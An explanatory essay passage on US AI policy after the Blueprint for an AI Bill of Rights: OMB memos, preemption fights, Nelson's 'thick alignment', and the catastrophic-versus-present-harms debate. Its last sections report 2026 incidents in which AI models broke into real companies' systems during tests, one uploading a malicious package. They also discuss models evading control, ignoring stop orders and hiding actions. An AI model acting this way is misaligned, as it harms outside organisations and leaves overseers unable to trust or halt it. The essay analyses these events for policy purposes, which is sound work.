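Binding rules did not settle the question of enforcement either. OMB had let each agency judge risk for itself, and an agency could meet the requirement on paper with one word. M-24-10 also applied only to the government's own AI, including systems it bought from companies. Biden's order did require developers of the most powerful models to give the government information about them, but he relied on the Defense Production Act for that.

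### What President Trump revoked, and what survived

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Blueprint was a white paper with no legal force, so there was nothing for him to revoke. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's page for it is still online in the Biden administration's archive, under a notice that describes the site as historical material "frozen in time".

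The revocation did not cancel M-24-10 either. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that it ended the order but did not address what agencies had done under it. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, Trump told his advisers to review all actions taken under the old order, according to the text in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, and gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 60 days to revise its memo. M-24-10 remained in place until 3 April 2025, when OMB replaced it with M-25-21. In the new memo, OMB promised faster adoption of AI along with "strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy".

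The comparison by Friedler and Selbst shows which safeguards remained:

| Safeguard | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required | Kept |
| Impact assessment with independent review | Required | Kept, with less detail |
| Monitoring after launch | Required | Kept |
| Human review and appeals | Required where practicable | Kept |
| Consulting the public | Where appropriate | Kept, where appropriate |
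| Stopping AI that doesn't comply | Required | Kept |
| Telling people whom a decision harms | Required | Removed |
| Letting people opt out | Required | Removed |
| Reducing discrimination | Covered unlawful discrimination, "harmful bias" and lost equity | Covers effects that may break civil rights law |

OMB also merged two categories, AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety, into one called "high-impact" AI. The new category covers much the same systems, but OMB no longer presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used in elections or for many purposes in education, such as admissions and detecting cheating.

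The new memo has about 9,700 words, down from 14,700, and its drafters may have removed some passages just to shorten it. For instance, OMB dropped a sentence telling agencies to show that AI suited a task better than other approaches, but it still wants a comparison with existing processes. Brevity doesn't explain why OMB dropped notice and opt-outs, which were separate requirements, and it probably doesn't explain why the words "equity" and "bias" disappeared altogether. Friedler and Selbst think OMB probably meant to weaken the protections against discrimination, and the evidence supports them.

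They still find the continuity more striking than the changes. In their view, any large government needs a document that turns broad principles into tasks for very different agencies, from one that looks for invasive bullfrogs to one that treats veterans. But that document could take another form. Canada has its agencies fill in a questionnaire that produces a risk score, with stricter procedures for higher scores. An agency there can lower its score by taking precautions, whereas OMB sets minimum practices for every high-impact system.

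There were also legal reasons for keeping much of the memo. Congress still required guidance, and Trump's own 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government remained in force. Some of the people were also the same, including Lynne Parker, a senior OSTP official in 2025 who had worked there under both Trump and Biden. The fact that so many safeguards survived is therefore only weak evidence that the new administration accepted the Blueprint's reasoning. The administration kept the duties that agencies carry out internally but removed two of the protections that a person could use against an agency.

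Another order made the narrower wording on discrimination matter more. In April 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14281 against disparate-impact liability, the rule that a practice can be illegal because of its unequal results even if nobody intended them. He wrote that the doctrine "violates our Constitution" and directed agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. An executive order can't repeal the statutes or court decisions behind the doctrine, and Friedler and Selbst say that Trump's position misstates current law. But the order guides the officials who decide which cases to bring.

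Disparate impact is especially important for software because a hiring tool can pass women at 70% of the men's rate, as in the earlier example, without anyone intending it, and an applicant would struggle to prove intent by examining a model. If agencies need to worry only about illegal discrimination, and the president says that unintended disparities are not illegal, most of what the Blueprint calls algorithmic discrimination is no longer their concern. The Justice Department moved further in this direction with its 2026 opinion against the old hiring guidelines.

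### The states and the fight over preemption

Venkatasubramanian had also hoped for help from state legislatures, and some of it came from Republican states. An Oklahoma bill for an "AI Bill of Rights" failed, but Nelson told 99% Invisible that it contained all five of the Blueprint's principles and was stronger than the Blueprint in places. She said the same five principles were in the AI Bill of Rights that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed in late 2025. He added measures on deepfakes, sexual images of children and the use of algorithms in health insurance decisions.

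Nelson is not a neutral judge of how far her ideas have spread, and she cited no shared passages like those linking the Blueprint to M-24-10. Both proposals use the Blueprint's name, which suggests that it gave politicians a popular label, but the principles are general enough that legislators could have reached them by other routes. Her examples are better evidence for her main point, that the concerns cross party lines.

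States have also passed AI laws that don't use the name. According to Nelson, Colorado tried to cover discrimination, deepfakes and harms to young people in a single law. Texas limited its rule on discrimination to intentional cases, so it wouldn't cover the hiring tool. California requires police departments to disclose when officers use generative AI to write reports. Utah requires some disclosures from businesses that use generative AI and later added rules for mental health chatbots, as Matsui (2025), a Democratic congresswoman from California, noted in a letter opposing federal limits on such laws. These laws overlap with the Blueprint's principles, especially notice, but that doesn't show that legislators drew on the Blueprint.

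Matsui wrote in November 2025 because the White House was planning an order against state AI laws. Trump signed it in December. He directed federal agencies to sue states whose AI laws were "onerous" and to restrict their access to some federal money. He also asked for a proposal to Congress on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The proposal was supposed to leave in place lawful state measures to protect children. OSTP, which had once hoped states would build on its principles, was now helping to plan how to override their laws. Its new director, Michael Kratsios, gave few details of the proposal when he appeared before a House subcommittee in January, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026).

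The White House published its recommendations on 20 March 2026. McGuireWoods' *White House Releases AI Legislative Recommendations* (2026) describes a single federal standard meant to spare companies from competing state rules. States "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", the White House wrote in a passage quoted by PYMNTS, because development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. States would keep some powers, including the power to set requirements for the AI they buy. The exception for children was less clear. A later Lawfare analysis suggested that it might protect only general laws that happen to cover AI and leave child-safety laws written specifically for AI open to preemption, which would be hard to reconcile with the December order.

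The main argument for preemption is that companies can't reasonably follow dozens of different laws. Nelson thinks companies overstate the burden. She told 99% Invisible that insurers and employers already deal with different rules in each state. She also argued that nobody yet knows whether Colorado's approach works better than Texas's or California's, and that the way to find out is to let the states finish putting their laws into effect. This is a good argument for a period of experiment but a weaker one for permanent differences, and Nelson herself expects successful state laws to build pressure for a federal one.

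The president can't displace state laws on his own. *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People*, by EPIC, a privacy group that co-hosted one of OSTP's panels in 2021, points out that the March recommendations changed no federal or state law. The preemption they describe would take an act of Congress, and by spring 2026 Congress had not passed one.

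## The authors' later views on AI harms and AI safety

All four officials have since moved to universities or research centres, and they don't share a position on AI safety. Nelson, who has said the most on the subject, sees advanced AI as a real danger but thinks the researchers who study it define the problem too narrowly. Venkatasubramanian told the Senate in 2023 that AI was not about to bring down humanity. Friedler has concentrated on the rules for federal agencies, and Fields-Meyer on the power of technology companies over ordinary people.

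### Nelson on thick alignment

"Alignment" is the work of getting AI systems to do what people want, in keeping with human values. Nelson calls the usual version of it "thin," a term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who used a wink as his example. *Culture in the Code* (2026) explains that in a thin description, a wink is only a rapid muscle contraction, the same as a twitch. A thick description includes what the person meant by it. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz turned this distinction into a way of studying cultures, and Nelson, now a professor at the institute where Geertz worked, applied it to AI.

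Alondra Nelson was using the phrase "thick alignment" by June 2023, according to an attendee's notes on a panel, *2023-06-06 at IAS* (2023). In a lecture at Oxford, described in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson*, she called ordinary alignment work "much too narrow a response" to the challenges of AI. Thick alignment would also analyse how people use a system, what incentives lie behind it and who holds power over whom.

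Nelson's clearest example is facial recognition. A system meant to identify people correctly 98% of the time is aligned by the thin standard if it does so in tests. But she told 99% Invisible that facial recognition had misidentified more than half a dozen people in the Detroit area after someone had decided that the product worked.

Both things can easily be true. If police run 1,000 searches with a system that scores 98%, about 20 will give a wrong answer. Officers who treat a match as a tip and check it against other evidence may clear most of those 20 people without meeting them, while officers who treat it as proof may arrest them. The score is the same either way, so a tester who looks only at the score can't tell a fairly safe use of the software from a dangerous one. Someone has to find out what the police do with the results, and keep checking, because their habits may change.

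Nelson makes the same point about chatbots in *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (2026), a conversation with Caroline Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. People use chatbots for therapy and companionship, and Nelson said that in some cases this had led young people to self-harm and suicide. The companies had probably done some minimal safety testing. A thick approach would have involved anticipating these very human uses and raising the problem before release.

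Nelson's model is the research on ethical, legal and social implications that began with the Human Genome Project. When a Chinese researcher edited human genes, years of such discussion had prepared the international community to condemn the experiment almost at once, though Nelson admits that it had not prevented it. This is a modest success, since quick agreement that a company did wrong does little for a family that has lost a child.

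Thick alignment is also never complete. A company can measure whether its system reaches 98%, but not whether it has listened to enough people, and communities want different things. Roman Mars, who hosts 99% Invisible, doubted that he had thick alignment with President Trump. Nelson conceded the point and took some comfort from the similar bills in Republican states, but those bills don't show who should decide when values conflict. She raises that question about Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has written a "constitution" of values for them. She doesn't have a procedure for answering it, though she sees hope in projects that gather public opinion on a large scale.

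*AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), by Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar, argues that the technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate. It says that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies a technology together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the "current and potential dangers" of advanced AI. Nelson describes this approach as a collaboration with safety researchers as well as a criticism of them.

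Some alignment researchers have taken up her idea. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) extends the thick approach to the relationship between one person and one AI system, and argues that many problems would remain even if developers could steer their models effectively. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which also cites her, is about aligning institutions along with AI.

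### Nelson on deregulation and the power to stop a release

In *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative*, Nelson (2025) rejected the idea that law can never keep up with technology. She argued that ridesharing companies deliberately got ahead of the rules by claiming that their apps made them a new kind of business to which taxi regulations didn't apply. She wants governments to apply existing law to AI, add new law where it is needed and revise it as systems change. She cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which the plaintiffs argue that a firm that sells screening software should count as an employer under discrimination law. The case tests the gap in hiring law that Engler had pointed out in 2022.

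In January 2026 she turned to President Trump's claim to be deregulating AI. Nelson (2026) called this account misleading in *The mirage of AI deregulation*, an article in the journal *Science*. She granted that the administration had rescinded Biden-era policies, but thought it was steering the industry harder than before by means that people don't usually call regulation. A week later, in Data & Society's *One Year Later* (2026), a public discussion, she listed some of them:

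- buying stakes in companies such as Intel
- using trade policy to control supplies of chips and minerals
- restricting visas, which affects AI researchers
- choosing which research to fund
- trying to stop states from making their own AI rules

Nelson mainly objects that outsiders can't hold officials to account for these decisions. An agency that writes a regulation normally has to announce it and invite comments, and courts can review the result. When officials negotiate a share purchase in private, the public learns about it afterwards. Her claim that the new methods involve no judicial review is slightly overstated, since people can challenge tariffs and visa rules in court, but her point about notice and comment is sounder.

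Data & Society (2026), a research institute, found both real deregulation and heavy intervention. The administration had withdrawn guidance on harms such as algorithmic discrimination. It was also reducing the risk for investors in data centres, opening foreign markets to American AI and taking stakes in important firms. This account fits the evidence better than the word "mirage" does. Much of the deregulation is real for the people the Blueprint was about, such as a job applicant who wants to know why software rejected her. A government stake in Intel may affect the supply of chips, but it doesn't help her.

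Nelson has criticized alignment research, but she also worries about advanced AI. In April 2026 she told 99% Invisible that there were "significant concerns" about it, and that she didn't care whether people called it superintelligence or artificial general intelligence. She worried that a powerful system could link the data that separate federal agencies hold on each person and find connections that nobody could otherwise discover. She was also concerned about autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Users had reported agents deleting all their emails or wiping a hard drive. She didn't think the agents had done this on purpose, but she could imagine a more powerful one acting with "a bit more intentionality".

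She thinks people give up on regulating such systems too early. She said companies "can actually be told not to build a thing", but then qualified this by saying that government can't tell a company what to create, though it can forbid the company to release a system without certain controls. She thinks someone should have the final decision on release, or be able to limit how long a system runs and how much data it can reach. She would want federal law for this, although she defends the states' experiments elsewhere. These powers would be much stronger than anything in the Blueprint, which only asked developers to be willing not to deploy an unsafe system.

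In a talk on 22 October 2026, Nelson turned to the earlier question of who gets to build the future. Hendrix and Tucker (2026) published the talk in *The Edge Dialogues with Dr. Alondra Nelson*. She began with the manifesto of Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that Peter Thiel helped to launch. In it, the firm cites a nuclear-powered car that Ford proposed in 1958 and the commercial space flights that Arthur C. Clarke expected in 1968, and blames their absence on a loss of nerve. Nelson has spent 18 months reading documents like this one. They matter to regulation because investors choose what to fund long before there is a product to test, when the public has no comparable say.

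### Venkatasubramanian on ordinary failures

Venkatasubramanian returned to Brown, where he directs a centre on responsible technology. On 8 March 2023 he testified before the Senate's homeland security committee. His statement, *Hearing on AI* (Venkatasubramanian, 2023), listed AI failures. Cameras in delivery vans penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, and the drivers lost bonuses. Policing software kept sending officers to neighbourhoods they already visited, because arrests there became data for the next prediction. He said AI was neither magic nor "about to bring about the downfall of humanity".

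He wanted Congress to write the Blueprint's main ideas into law and apply them to companies as well as government. Independent testers would examine a system before deployment and keep examining it afterwards, and reporting would be mandatory.

He seems to have held the same view in July 2025. According to Brown University's *Brown computer scientist on generative AI’s opportunities, threats* (2025), he thought many fears about AI were overblown and compared AI to a calculator. "It's not alive. It's not conscious. It's us," he said. He also said that generative AI gave B-minus or C-plus answers and was unlikely to replace work that required creativity or experience. He was judging the systems of mid-2025, and today's are far better.

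His remark about consciousness doesn't depend on that grade, but it isn't very reassuring, because a system can do damage without being conscious. He had given the Senate a better reason for concern, which is that machine-learning developers write algorithms that produce other algorithms, and so "we don't actually know for sure whether and how these algorithms work". Researchers who fear a catastrophe base that fear on much the same fact.

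### Friedler and Fields-Meyer

Friedler's later work is mostly about what happens to protections once agencies have to apply them. Her 2025 article with Selbst on the two OMB memos covers systems that agencies use now. She also sat on the June 2023 panel with Nelson, William Isaac of DeepMind and Brian Christian, who wrote a well-known book on alignment. They were there for a working group on AI policy related to the Blueprint. The attendee's notes, *2023-06-06 at IAS*, list risks ranging from bias and disruption at work to extinction, but they don't record Friedler's view on extinction.

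Fields-Meyer worked in the White House until 2024, including as a senior policy adviser to Vice President Kamala Harris, and then became a fellow at Harvard's Ash Center. Fields-Meyer's *Tech Policy that (Actually) Serves the People* sets out three aims for technology policy. "Agency" means protecting people's rights and giving them more power and choice. "Economic security" covers affordable prices and workers' power. "Opportunity" means that small businesses and new founders can compete, and that powerful technologies help with ordinary people's problems.

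This agenda is wider than the Blueprint's. Fields-Meyer objects, for example, to landlords and supermarket chains that use algorithms to push up rents and grocery prices. The Blueprint's five protections would not do much about that, because a rent-setting program could work reliably, treat every group alike, protect tenants' data and come with a notice and a helpline, and still raise everyone's rent. So far, though, the agenda consists of research questions, such as which policies would return decisions about technology to ordinary people. He doesn't discuss catastrophic risk in it, but it is a short statement of research plans, so the omission is weak evidence of his views on the subject.

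### Does catastrophic risk crowd out present harms?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The same day, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas (a vice president at Google) and colleagues warned that the statement could itself do harm by distracting regulators and researchers from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse.

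In her conversation with Green, Nelson blamed part of the public's mistrust of AI on people who released a powerful product and then announced that it might cause human extinction. Surveys do find high mistrust, but she cited none that separates the effect of extinction warnings from that of worries about jobs or children.

The statement's organisers answered in TIME that most signatories were academics who didn't work for industry. They called the choice between present harms and future risks a false dichotomy, because the two have common causes.

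None of these writers measured whether attention to catastrophic risks crowds out other AI laws. This is plausible, since legislators have limited time, but hard to see in California in 2024. Legislators there passed SB 1047, a bill to stop AI models from causing mass casualties or huge financial losses. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* contrasts this idea of safety with a broader one that includes discrimination and bias. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill but, as Nelson noted, signed 18 other AI bills that year, including measures on election deepfakes and protections for actors. One year in one state can't settle the question, and nobody can count the bills that legislators never wrote.

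President Trump set back both AI safety and efforts to address AI harms when he revoked Executive Order 14110. The revocation ended the reporting requirement for the most powerful models and the instruction to protect people's rights.

The same institutions could provide much of what the two sides want. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* proposes testing any AI used in a "safety‑critical or rights‑critical" setting for robustness against attack, and creating a confidential database of near misses like the one in aviation. Nelson's proposed power to halt a release would be useful against both a discriminatory hiring tool and a dangerous agent. Researchers from both fields have met to discuss these issues, for example at the November 2023 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024).

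The tests would have to differ. An examiner of hiring software compares how often it passes men and women, while an examiner of an autonomous agent has to find out whether it stays within its limits when it has a chance to exceed them. Neither test would detect the other problem, so a shared regulator would need staff and money for both, and one kind of testing could still crowd out the other when the regulator divides its budget.

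Safety researchers have a stronger reply than the one about common causes. They argue that control has to come first, because a system that can evade its developers' intentions can defeat every other protection. Testing is useful only if the system behaves in use as it did in the test, explanations and audits need accurate records, and a human fallback works only while people can overrule the system or switch it off.

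This argument is persuasive for agents that can act on other computers, but it has little to do with software that scores résumés, which can't evade anyone and may do harm while working exactly as its developers intended. Nobody lost control of an AI system in the Detroit cases either, and a developer who completely solved the control problem could still sell the police a product that gets innocent people arrested.

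### The 2026 incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, which don't include another incident reported by UK government testers.

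Meta also confirmed that one of its models had entered a real company's systems during testing, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google confirmed the same about one of its models, according to The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

These incidents make it hard to treat control as a distraction from real harm, because the models entered the systems of real organisations and did not have to be conscious to do so. Both sides favour a power to halt a model's release, but the incidents show that this power would not prevent damage during a test. Tests need their own safeguards, such as an outside check that the test computers are cut off from the internet.

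These incidents are weaker evidence that models evade their developers' intentions. The Claude models were carrying out tasks people had given them, had false information about where they were, and used a connection people had left open. Anthropic found recklessness, which falls short of a plan to escape. A thick analysis would also ask who set up the tests, whether they were in a hurry, and who checked their work. A correct configuration would probably have prevented the four break-ins, but models from three companies entered real systems within a few months, so it would be unwise to rely on configuration alone. Anthropic was also judging its own models, and Venkatasubramanian's call for independent testing applies to such assessments as much as to hiring tools.

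Researchers could settle much of the dispute by measuring whether attention to catastrophic risk crowds out work on discrimination and privacy. They could compare how much time and money agencies, legislatures and funders spent on these issues before and after May 2023, and see whether those that took up catastrophic risk cut this work more than similar bodies that didn't. Larger cuts at the bodies that took up catastrophic risk would show that Richards and colleagues were right to worry.

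A trial could show whether shared institutions work. One independent body would examine both hiring software and autonomous agents, with the power to stop either from going on sale. The measure of success would be how many faults it found that the companies had missed. Completed forms would prove little. The Justice Department, for example, listed the key risks of its systems as "None".

To study control, researchers need properly isolated tests in which a model has good reason to think its surroundings are real. They should check whether the model stays within its limits, stops when told to and leaves an accurate record. If models do this reliably as they become more capable, the 2026 break-ins will look like bad engineering that ordinary fixes can address. But if a model ignores an order to stop and hides what it did, auditors can no longer trust its logs or test results, which would also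 matter to job applicants if an employer had put such a model in charge of hiring.
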